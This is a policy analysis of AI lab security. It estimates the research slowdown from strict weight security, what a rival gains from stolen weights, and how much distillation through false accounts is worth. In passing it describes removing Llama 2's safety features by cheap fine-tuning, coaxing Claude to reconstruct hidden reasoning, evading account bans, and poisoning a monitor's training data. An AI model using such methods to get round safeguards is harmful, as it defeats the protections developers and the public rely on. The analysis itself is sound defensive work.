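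The Apollo Research employee still wanted labs to accept the slowdown and called it "a minimal price to pay" when developing a technology that could cause extreme harm. Weak security can also ruin safety research. For example, an attacker could tamper with the data a lab uses to train a monitor so that the monitor misses the behavior it is supposed to catch.

### The nearest available numbers

Nobody appears to have published a measured slowdown for an AI lab under strict security, or a survey asking researchers to estimate one. The SL5 standard was meant to preserve the speed of innovation, but it gives no figure either. Brundage's 50 percent was a hypothetical example, and the LessWrong comment that called SL5 "a large tax" included no estimate.

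Lifland reports the closest figures, which come from the AI Futures Project's model. They concern deliberate limits on the pace of AI development, but security that keeps new models from researchers would have a similar effect to a compulsory wait.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define two such limits. (The first author is Lifland, so their post is not independent of his estimates.) Under a "deployment lag", a lab may use only models of a certain age for AI research, or models no more capable than those it had trained by then. Under a "freeze", it may not use any model above a set level of capability. A slow security review of each new model would act like a lag. Keeping all models above some threshold away from researchers until the lab had better protection would act like a freeze.

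Lifland's estimates for Anthropic's 14-day wait and for the longer one that Amodei proposes cover two milestones:

| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. The model applies the longer wait to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only AI models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably cause less delay, unless the government agency in charge used its discretion to lengthen the wait.

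Both waits delay full automation of AI research by roughly their own length, and they delay the later milestone by about twice that long. The delay probably grows because a model that arrives late also delays the models it would have helped build.

A delay of this kind can be turned into an average slowdown:

average slowdown = delay / (time at full speed + delay)

In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project used 18 months as an example of the time from fully automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Over that period, a four-week delay is an average slowdown of about 5 percent, and a delay of 3.5 to 5 months is a slowdown of 16 to 22 percent. The percentages would be lower if the wait began long before those 18 months. Still, security whose only effect was to give researchers each new model two or three months late might come close to the 20 percent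 break-even slowdown in the earlier example.

In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay sets the company back only two to three days because its other research continued. A lab that stopped only pretraining while moving into a secure building might therefore lose little time, but one that had to stop all research could lose up to the full six weeks.

The estimates for waiting periods could be too low for strict security, because they leave out approvals, code checks and the loss of internet access. They could also be too high, because a lab that put its researchers and its newest model on the same isolated network wouldn't have to make the researchers wait to use the model.

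The delay caused by withholding models would also change over time. The AI Futures Project expects its nine-month rule to have a larger effect if AI would otherwise improve very quickly. It also expects the rule to allow faster progress than limits on research computing power at lower levels of capability, and slower progress at higher levels. Keeping new models from researchers would therefore probably slow a lab least today and most around the time the lab built an automated researcher, which is also when strict security would be most valuable.

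### How a lab could measure the slowdown

A lab could measure the slowdown by randomly assigning similar teams to work inside or outside a secured cluster. It would give them the same problems, models and computing power, then compare their progress:

security slowdown = 1 − (speed inside / speed outside)

For example, the teams could try to reach a fixed test score with half the usual computing power. If the teams outside took eight weeks on average and the teams inside took ten, the slowdown would be 20 percent. Counting experiments would be a less reliable measure, because teams that had to wait for approval might run fewer experiments but plan them better.

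The trial would need separate results for training, debugging, interpretability and other safety work, since an average could hide a severe loss in one of them. It would also have to last several months, because the first weeks would probably exaggerate the slowdown while researchers learned the rules and engineers fixed the worst obstacles. The teams could swap places halfway through to reduce the effect of differences in skill.

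A small trial would miss most of the loss from reduced sharing, because the secured teams could still benefit from discoveries elsewhere in the lab. The lab could measure that loss by moving whole departments into the secured cluster at different times and seeing how progress changed after each move.

An easier first step would be to record how long researchers already wait for approvals, code reviews and data transfers. These records would show which rules take the most time, but not which experiments researchers never tried because getting permission was too much trouble.

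## What stolen weights would give a rival

Estimates of how much a rival would gain from stolen weights come mostly from forecasts and from break-ins that didn't reach the weights. A lab can measure how much its own security slows it down, but it can't run an experiment in which a rival steals its best model.

### How likely a theft is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed theft of weights, and none seems to have come to light in the year since. The leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND cites don't contradict this, because the report treats leakage separately from theft. It mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

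In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies had probably been able to use it, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Nothing in the report suggests that anyone copied the weights. An intruder who can only use a model on its owner's servers loses access when the owner closes the account.

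Three researchers from the startup Hacktron got deeper into a lab's own systems when they broke into OpenAI and reached a repository of internal code, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The researchers reported the problem, and OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours. Deutscher dates the intrusion to late June, but Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, and Harjas both date it to late July. None of the three describes the researchers reaching any weights.

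If three people with a commercially available AI model could reach a lab's internal code within days, a state, which is a much stronger attacker, could probably do at least as well. But this is better evidence about the theft of methods than of weights, because code files are small and many employees need them every day.

Dean's forecasts draw on anonymous polls held at AI security workshops. One poll asked whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean reports "strong consensus" that one would, and takes it as a sign that current security is far from stopping a state. The respondents had chosen to attend the workshops, so they probably take the threat more seriously than most people in their profession.

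The poll's long deadline also makes the risk in any single year sound higher than it is. If the consensus amounted to a 90 percent chance, and the risk were constant from April 2025 to the end of 2029, the chance would be about 38 percent a year, somewhat below the 50 percent used in earlier examples for a year without strict security. The poll also covered any state and any frontier American model, so the chance that China takes one particular lab's best model in a given year would be lower still.

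Dean's own estimates start from the number of people who could help a thief. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic worked with model weights in late 2024, and that about 0.5 percent of staff with sensitive access were spies or under pressure from a foreign state. The second figure is based loosely on the Manhattan Project. Together, these assumptions imply that about five people with access to the weights were compromised.

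Repeated attempts also raise the chance of theft. Dean counts a lab as meeting a security level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping a theft by attackers of the matching class within two months. If such a lab faced ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 40 percent of the time. The attempts would probably not be fully independent, since a lab learns from those it detects, but a persistent attacker also learns from its attempts.

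### What a thief can do with the file

A thief who has the weights and enough chips can use them in several ways, each with its own limits:

| Use | What the rival gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | All of its abilities, in private | Chips |
| Remove its safeguards | Help with tasks the model would refuse | Few for a skilled developer |
| Fine-tune it | A version suited to the rival's own tools and tasks | Good training data |
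| Train other models on its answers | Smaller models that keep much of its ability | Chips, and some loss of quality |
| Use it for research | Faster coding and experiments | Chips, and the rival's own methods |

Removing the safeguards can be very cheap. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes researchers who bypassed the safety features of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for about $200 using a single rented chip. They used LoRA, which retrains a model cheaply by adding a small number of new weights. The same work on a frontier model would cost more, but still very little compared with training one.

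A rival lab would gain more from querying its own copy of the model without limit than from getting answers without safety restrictions. The owner couldn't ban the rival's account or slow its queries, and the rival could record the probability the model assigned to every possible next word, which is more useful for training another model than the finished answer. Answers without safety restrictions matter most to criminals and terrorists. A rival lab mainly wants help with programming and research, which public models already give.

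If a rival sold access to the stolen model, customers might recognise the model from its answers. To keep the theft secret, the rival could use the model only internally, or train its own model on the stolen model's answers and sell access to that.

The rival can also improve the stolen model somewhat by training it further. But the weights don't include the methods for training a new, larger model, so the rival has to use its own unless it also steals the owner's methods or the stolen model is good enough to work them out.

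### Why the lag limits the gain

On the day a thief starts using a stolen model, it has what the owner had when the thief began copying it. It can't jump past the owner, so the gain in months is at most the thief's lag behind the stolen model. Copying the file and getting it to run well take up part of that:

theft gain = lag behind the stolen model − months needed to copy and deploy it

If copying and deploying a stolen model takes one month, a rival eight months behind that model gains seven months from the theft, while a rival two months behind gains only one. Both estimates hold only if the rival's own models would have kept improving at the leader's pace without the theft.

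The lag behind an internal model is usually longer than the lag behind a public one. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *AI 2027*, point out that a company often takes a few months to release a model after seeing its first internal results, partly because it tests the model for dangerous behaviour. With the three-month gap between internal and public models that Brinton's figures implied, a rival eight months behind the public model is 11 months behind the internal one. Suppose it needs a month to copy and deploy either:

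| Model stolen | Lag behind the leader's best model before the theft | Lag afterwards | Theft gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest public model | 11 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Newest internal model | 11 months | 1 month | 10 months |

Release dates can understate a developer's lead. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had been working on o1 for many months and presumably had something about as good as R1 a few months before o1's launch.

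However, the rival may also have unreleased models. If its best internal model is two months ahead of its public one, its real lag in the example is nine months rather than 11. Published lags understate what the rival would gain from theft only if the leader holds its models back longer than the rival does.

Internal models may be somewhat harder to steal because fewer people and servers handle them. In *AI 2027*, only about 200 employees and 50 officials know the full abilities of OpenBrain's newest model, though several of them are spies. Sharing a model with partners widens access quickly. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, probably has thousands of users. But partners need only the model's answers, so a lab can share it while keeping every copy of the weights in its own data centers.

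### How far chips limit the use of stolen weights

A rival needs chips to run copies of a stolen model and to test the ideas those copies produce. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

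The comparison of two sites gives an idea of how much a chip shortage could reduce the value of a stolen model. It doesn't give the ratio between two countries or two AI companies, because Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and no American lab uses all its chips for a single purpose.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its chips to run 250,000 copies of a later model and 25 percent for experiments. A rival that stole the weights and had half as many chips could run the same number of copies on 12 percent of them. A rival with 7 percent as many chips as OpenBrain would need about 86 percent of them, leaving 14 percent for experiments, training and everything else. If it used only 6 percent, as OpenBrain does, it could run 17,500 copies.

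The rival would probably lose less than those numbers suggest, because extra copies bring diminishing returns. In the same scenario, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers, working at 30 times human speed, only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. But returns diminish partly because experiments also need chips, which the rival is short of.

A capable stolen model could help a rival make better use of the chips it had, but it couldn't quickly produce more of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a Chinese project that has to combine different kinds of chips, many of lower quality, using software that makes training slow and likely to fail. They expect an AI that programs well to fix much of this within about a month.

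The shortage also affects some uses much less than others. A spy agency that wanted to search foreign software for flaws might manage with a few thousand copies of the model. Replacing a lab's whole research staff or serving hundreds of millions of customers would take far more.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes in unusual detail how a theft could change a lead. In its scenario, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 is making the company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026. *AI 2027* supposes that if China stole Agent-1, China's research would speed up by nearly 50 percent too. It attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, so China's overall progress would speed up by only about a quarter.

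In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal a model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders must decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model that they might never be able to steal.

The scenario AI 2027 describes China waiting to steal OpenBrain's weights until the company has a stronger model. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, and China steals it in February. A monitoring system detects the transfer, and the American president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on the Chinese AI company DeepCent, but these do no serious immediate damage.

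By August, DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further. The company is two months behind OpenBrain and advancing at half its pace, mostly because it lacks chips. AI speeds up algorithmic progress tenfold at DeepCent and 25-fold at OpenBrain, compared with people working alone. OpenBrain reached a tenfold speedup in June, which matches the two-month lag.

DeepCent's lag therefore falls from six months to two, a reduction of two thirds. The earlier break-even examples assumed that a theft would cut the lag by three quarters. Both figures are assumptions, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one.

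The stolen weights also shouldn't be credited with exactly four months. By August, China had pooled much of its computing power in one project, and a spy had passed on the design of OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3. Without that help, DeepCent might have been more than two months behind. But without the theft, its lag would probably have grown beyond six months, because OpenBrain would have been using much better AI for its research. The scenario doesn't include a version of the same year without a theft, which a proper estimate of the gain would need.

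AI 2027 calls it a toss-up whether China would steal a second model, but leaves a second theft out of its scenario for two reasons. OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another theft harder and slower, and China, by then two to three months behind, had too little to gain. In the scenario, stealing another copy would take more than three months under OpenBrain's upload limit, and the intelligence agencies are confident that they would see a larger operation coming.

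The formula for the theft gain supports this decision. If a rival is three months behind and needs more than three months to copy a model, the stolen model would be no better than one it could have built in that time. The argument is weaker if the rival is falling further behind each month, or if the model is small enough to copy quickly, which is close to Greenblatt's reason for expecting a second theft.

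The scenario dates from April 2025, and some of its assumptions have held up better than others:

| | In *AI 2027* | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag | About six months before the theft | About four to eight months |
| Security of the leading lab's weights | Level 3 before the theft | Reportedly at or just below level 3 |
| Organisation of Chinese developers | One national effort, starting in mid-2026 | Separate companies releasing competing models |
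| Chips available to the thief | Half as many as the leading lab | One of China's largest sites has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one |

The first two rows make a theft like the one in the scenario look plausible, but the other two suggest that the thief would gain less from it, at least until the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips.

The stolen model might also be less capable than Agent-2. AI 2027 said that if the trend in AI abilities kept speeding up, models might by March 2027 reliably finish programming tasks that take a skilled person years. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours about half the time, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach about 60 hours by the end of March. Internal models may be well ahead of this, but probably not by enough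 to handle tasks that take years. In July 2025, AI 2027's authors moved their median forecast for a superhuman programmer back by a year and a half.

### How quickly a stolen model goes out of date

If the rival builds its own models at the leader's pace, the head start from a stolen model shrinks by a month every month:

head start left = lag at the time of the theft − months since the theft

If the rival lags by eight months, half the head start is gone after four months and all of it after eight, when the rival would have built an equally good model anyway. The earlier comparison of losses used a six-month half-life, which would still leave about 40 percent after eight months. That slower decline makes more sense for a rival that can build on the stolen model.

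If the task length METR measures keeps doubling at its November 2026 pace, a model eight months newer than another can handle tasks about 4.7 times as long. *AI 2027* cites METR's earlier estimate that this length doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024. At that pace, the newer model could handle tasks only about 2.2 times as long.

A year after a theft, at the newer pace, the owner's latest model could handle tasks about ten times as long as the stolen one could. A rival with the stolen model would still have a useful tool but would be competing against a much better one.

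The owner may already have a better version on the day of the theft. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain never really finishes training Agent-2 and updates its weights daily. A thief gets one day's version and has to train it further itself to keep up.

### When the stolen model can do research

If the stolen model can do much of the work of building its successor, it gives the rival a head start and also speeds up the rival's own research. The rival would still have fewer chips than the leader.

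Suppose the rival would move at half the leader's pace with equally good AI, as DeepCent does. The leader's new model triples the pace of algorithmic progress, while the rival's older model raises it by only 50%. In six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would in 18 months without AI. By the same measure, the rival makes 4.5 months of progress with its own model, or nine with the stolen one.

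Even with the stolen model, the rival falls another nine months of ordinary research behind. Without it, the rival would have fallen 13.5 months behind. A theft can therefore be very valuable even if the gap keeps growing.

A rival's lag on the day of the theft limits how far it jumps that day, but its gain over the following months should be measured against the lag it would otherwise have had. That lag grows quickly when the leader has an automated researcher and the rival does not. If the stolen model is an automated researcher, the published lag of four to eight months could be much too low a limit on the rival's gain.

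If the rival uses the stolen model to do the research for a better one, it can keep what it gained even after the stolen model becomes obsolete. But a rival with too few chips for the necessary experiments will be left with a model that becomes outdated like any other.

### What would settle the size of the gain

Much of the uncertainty comes from quantities that labs could measure themselves. A lab could give some of its research teams the newest internal model and others the best model from eight months earlier, then compare how quickly they solve the same problems. The difference would show roughly how much a rival eight months behind would gain from doing research with the newer model, ignoring the rival's shortage of chips. Setting some teams' computing budgets well below the lab's usual level would show how much of that gain remains when chips are scarce.

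Labs could also record when each internal model first reached the scores they later published for their public models. Those dates would replace the rough estimate of a three-month gap between internal and public models. If Chinese developers' dates also became known, analysts could compare both sides' internal models.

Researchers could use openly released weights to test whether having one model helps a developer build the next. Anyone with enough chips has been able to download Moonshot's K3 since July 2026, which gives a developer that trails Moonshot almost everything that stealing the weights would have. Researchers could follow such developers for a year, tracking the models they adapted from K3 separately from the ones they trained from scratch. If the models trained from scratch improved no faster than before, K3 would have given their makers a one-time gain that soon faded. If those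 models arrived sooner and needed less computing power, weights would be worth more than the lag suggests, and a theft could keep helping a rival after the stolen model was out of date.

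## What distillation gives away without a theft

A rival that can't steal a model can still train its own on that model's answers. This technique is called distillation, and most uses of it are uncontroversial. For example, Google distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, as Toner told the Senate. The dispute between American and Chinese companies is about using false accounts to distill a model against its owner's terms and build a competing one.

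### Training on another model's answers

The developer first chooses prompts in an area where its own model is weak, such as repairing large programs. It sends them to the stronger model and collects the answers, along with the reasoning behind them where it can. After removing mistakes and duplicates, it trains its own model to predict the remaining text word by word, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

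A small distillation project needs little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Data sets for leading models are much larger. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, puts them at around a million prompts and says getting good prompts is often the hardest part.

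Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The weaker model tries to solve problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. It has to learn from its own attempts, so the stronger model's answers can't replace them. But the stronger model can write the problems and grade the attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of converting a whole program to another programming language. Only a very capable model can tell whether every feature of the converted program still works. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as graders throughout training, because it would be too expensive and the grades would be unreliable.

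### What the answers leave out

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015, the student model learns to match all those probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough for this, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so a rival usually has to train its model on the finished text.

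Suppose a model gives one word a 30 percent chance of coming next. A customer who saw only the chosen words would have to repeat the query about 84 times to estimate that chance to within roughly five percentage points, and would learn about only one position in one answer. Someone with the weights could get the exact figure immediately.

| | Through a customer account | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
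| Next-word probabilities | Mostly hidden | Complete |
| Reasoning before the answer | Hidden or summarised | Complete |
| Number of queries | Limited by money and by bans | Limited by the thief's chips |
| Abilities transferred | Some of those the rival asks about | All of them |
| Models within reach | Those the owner offers to customers | Any whose file the thief can copy |

A student model learns much more from a worked solution than from a bare answer, and Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. American developers therefore hide the reasoning or show customers only a short summary. But *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes experiments in which student models still gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models provide. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around hidden reasoning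 by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine, step by step, the reasoning that led there. The result may differ from the model's original reasoning, but it can still serve as training data.

Account controls are the other main defence. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs buy it from resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' queries with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. A single query looks harmless, so Anthropic has to look for thousands of similar ones across seemingly unrelated accounts.

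A lab that sells its models through cloud companies sees even less. CNAS points out that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their questions and answers with the models' developers. A rival could divide its queries between OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and each would see only some of them.

Stricter account checks, like other restrictions on serving customers, might lose a lab some business but would hardly slow its research. For a lab that cares mainly about its lead, this is an important advantage over strict weight security.

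### The evidence from companies and governments

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, through about 49,000 false accounts, to four Chinese companies. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, adds up the figures from two disclosures:

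| Company | Exchanges | Disclosed in 2026 | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 10 June | Software engineering, long tasks, reasoning by AI agents |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 23 February | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 23 February | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 23 February | Reasoning, grading, replies that avoid censored topics |

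The rows add up to slightly more than 44.8 million because Anthropic rounded its February total down to 16 million. The Alibaba figure covers only 22 April to 5 June and comes from a letter to two senators, which Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* summarises. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic also linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. That figure may include the 3.4 million from February, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice.

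These are one company's allegations, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and campaigns for export controls on chips. But it gives some reasons for its confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's queries with the company's published plans.

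DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba, which was also accused, did not immediately answer a request for comment in June. According to AsiaOne's report, Chinese officials told American officials at a July meeting in Chengdu that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against cases of intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

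The White House made its own accusation on 23 April, in a memo from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to federal agencies. The memo described coordinated campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and tricks to make models reveal protected information, as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

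On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly warned that the same four companies, plus StepFun and Z.AI, had together extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

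In November two House committees, Homeland Security and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. But they drew on the September warning and consulted American AI developers, so they were partly restating the same evidence.

The amount of training data from these exchanges is also uncertain. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives MiniMax and Moonshot a combined 150 billion to 400 billion tokens by February. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, they would have collected about 16 billion, which is still close to the 20 billion that Lambert's team used to fine-tune its open model Olmo 3. The two companies therefore probably had enough data to make a noticeable difference. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000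 exchanges were too few to have much effect on its next model.

### How many months it is worth

It is much easier to show that Chinese companies distill American models on a large scale than to show how far behind they would be if they didn't. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, infers a large effect from the lag between the two countries' models. Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Mahmood argues that independent innovation explains this less well than a repeated cycle in which Chinese companies distill each new American model and release their own a few months later. Mahmood thinks the American lead might be far longer than seven months without distillation.

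Some of the evidence fits this. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its queries to that model within 24 hours. A developer that starts copying that quickly and then needs a few months for training would stay a few months behind.

A steady lag could have other causes, however. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in capabilities has stayed about the same because the gap in computing power has too. The lag also varied a lot before 2025. SCSP estimates that China trailed by about 26 points on Epoch's capabilities index in September 2023 and by only about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had widened again to about nine points.

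If distillation were the main influence, the gap should have kept shrinking as the practice spread in 2025. But most of the narrowing came earlier, around or before the time the American agencies say the campaigns began. Distillation may still have contributed. Mahmood cites a congressional committee's conclusion that DeepSeek very probably used OpenAI's models to build R1. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish causation, because benchmark scores can't distinguish the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

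CNAS makes a more careful case than Mahmood. It says distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower" but doesn't estimate how much it helps. It argues in part that well-run companies in a very competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't benefit them. It also notes that China has a less developed industry for supplying expert-written training data, which suggests that its AI companies get much of that data from American models.

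Both arguments show that distillation is useful to these companies, but a company might do it mainly to save money. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, writes that American labs pay human experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning, while Chinese labs get similar material more cheaply from American models. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. If Chinese companies had to hire them, their costs would rise, but the delay might last only as long as it took to set up the work.

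An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Toner's view is closer to theirs.

A proper measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that a single training run at this scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The available experiments are much smaller. Epoch looked at what happened when DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba:

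| Model | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students kept most of their teacher's ability in mathematics but lost much more in science, especially the smaller students. Epoch calculated that distillation reduced the computing power needed to reach a given science score several-fold, and the computing power needed for a given mathematics score by a factor of hundreds or more. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the reduction is several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but not remove it.

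A saving in computing power can be converted roughly into months:

months saved = 12 × log(compute saving) / log(leader's yearly growth)

Suppose that better chips, larger budgets and improved methods multiply the leader's effective computing power by ten each year. If distillation cut the computing power the follower needs to a half, it would save the follower 3.6 months; a cut to a third would save 5.7 months, and a cut to a fifth 8.4 months. These figures are probably too high, because computing power is not the follower's only constraint and distillation helps mainly with the later stages of training, not the whole of its work. A gain of a few months is plausible, but the evidence is also consistent with a gain of one month or eight months.

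The gain from distillation may be shrinking as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of small models trained on the same problems by distillation, reinforcement learning or both. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either alone. Distillation was therefore most useful in these experiments as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The experiments tested the combined method only on models with at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

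Beren and Lambert reach a similar view from experience. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1's reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples to start from, and that this worked, though less efficiently. Beren thinks it is harder to build varied tasks and reliable automatic checks, which a developer has to do for itself. Lambert still expects distillation to help a good deal when a developer moves into a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead.

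### Released models and internal ones

Distillation works only on models that a rival can query, so it reduces the value of weight security much more for public models than for internal ones.

Suppose a rival needs five months to match a model once it can distill it, 12 months if it can't, and one month to copy and deploy stolen weights. These are invented figures, and each theft happens on the day the lab finishes the model:

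| What the lab does with the model | Time for the rival to match it without theft | Months gained by theft |
|---|---|---|
| Releases it immediately | 5 months | 4 months |
| Releases it after three months | 8 months | 7 months |
| Never releases it | 12 months | 11 months |

Keeping a model internal protects it from distillation but makes its weights more worth stealing. The break-even slowdown, at which strict security loses as much lead time as it saves, is therefore higher for an internal model than for one already on sale.

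Lambert notes that labs use their strongest internal models to write training data for the models they sell, so a rival that distills a public model also gets some of the internal model's abilities. He also says that teams building open models have had trouble using the newest models as teachers and have often got better results from smaller ones. Restricting only the most advanced model might therefore do less to stop distillation than its owner hopes.

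Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies in April 2026. In its June letter, Anthropic warned that distilling its other models could help China reach Mythos's abilities sooner. By September, according to the two House committees, an American developer had found that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview.

Z.AI probably could not query Mythos as freely as a public model, so it seems to have caught up in about five months by other means, including whatever it learned from weaker American models. If so, the 12 months in the example may be too long for some abilities. The committees conclude that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, but the gap in their own example is only slightly shorter, at about five months. That example also covers only one narrow ability, and a rival may need longer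 to match a restricted model's other abilities.

Few labs could protect themselves by keeping every model internal. Lambert expects that no leading lab will soon stop selling access to its models through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses, because those sales are so basic to the business. In practice, labs mostly have to decide how long to hold back each new model and which customers get it first.

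### Whether the lag grows as access tightens

If distillation is worth several months, the lag should grow once American companies make their models harder to distill. They have begun to do so, and the first accounts suggest that this is slowing Chinese developers. Constantin reports that a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters the safeguards had slowed the company's work. A source also partly blamed such safeguards for the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5. That delay is better evidence than most because the model had missed or was about to miss its November date when new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on the 19th, so those limits are unlikely to be the main cause.

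The test is far from clean, though, because Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers have also turned to Google. As long as one leading American company's models are easier to copy than the others', Chinese developers lose some convenience and perhaps some quality, but they still have a strong model to distill from.

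The new limits on chips also make it harder to say what caused any later delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese companies losing access to chips and to American models at the same time. Comparing companies could help separate the two effects. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, while Z.AI has started using its own data center with Chinese chips. If the chip limits matter most, Moonshot should fall further behind than Z.AI.

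Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs depend more on distillation than labs inside large technology companies, which can train on data from their other businesses. If that is right, the safeguards should slow Moonshot and Z.AI more than Alibaba. But when the piece was published, Anthropic had not yet publicly accused any of the large companies. It has since attributed the biggest distillation campaign it has identified to Alibaba.

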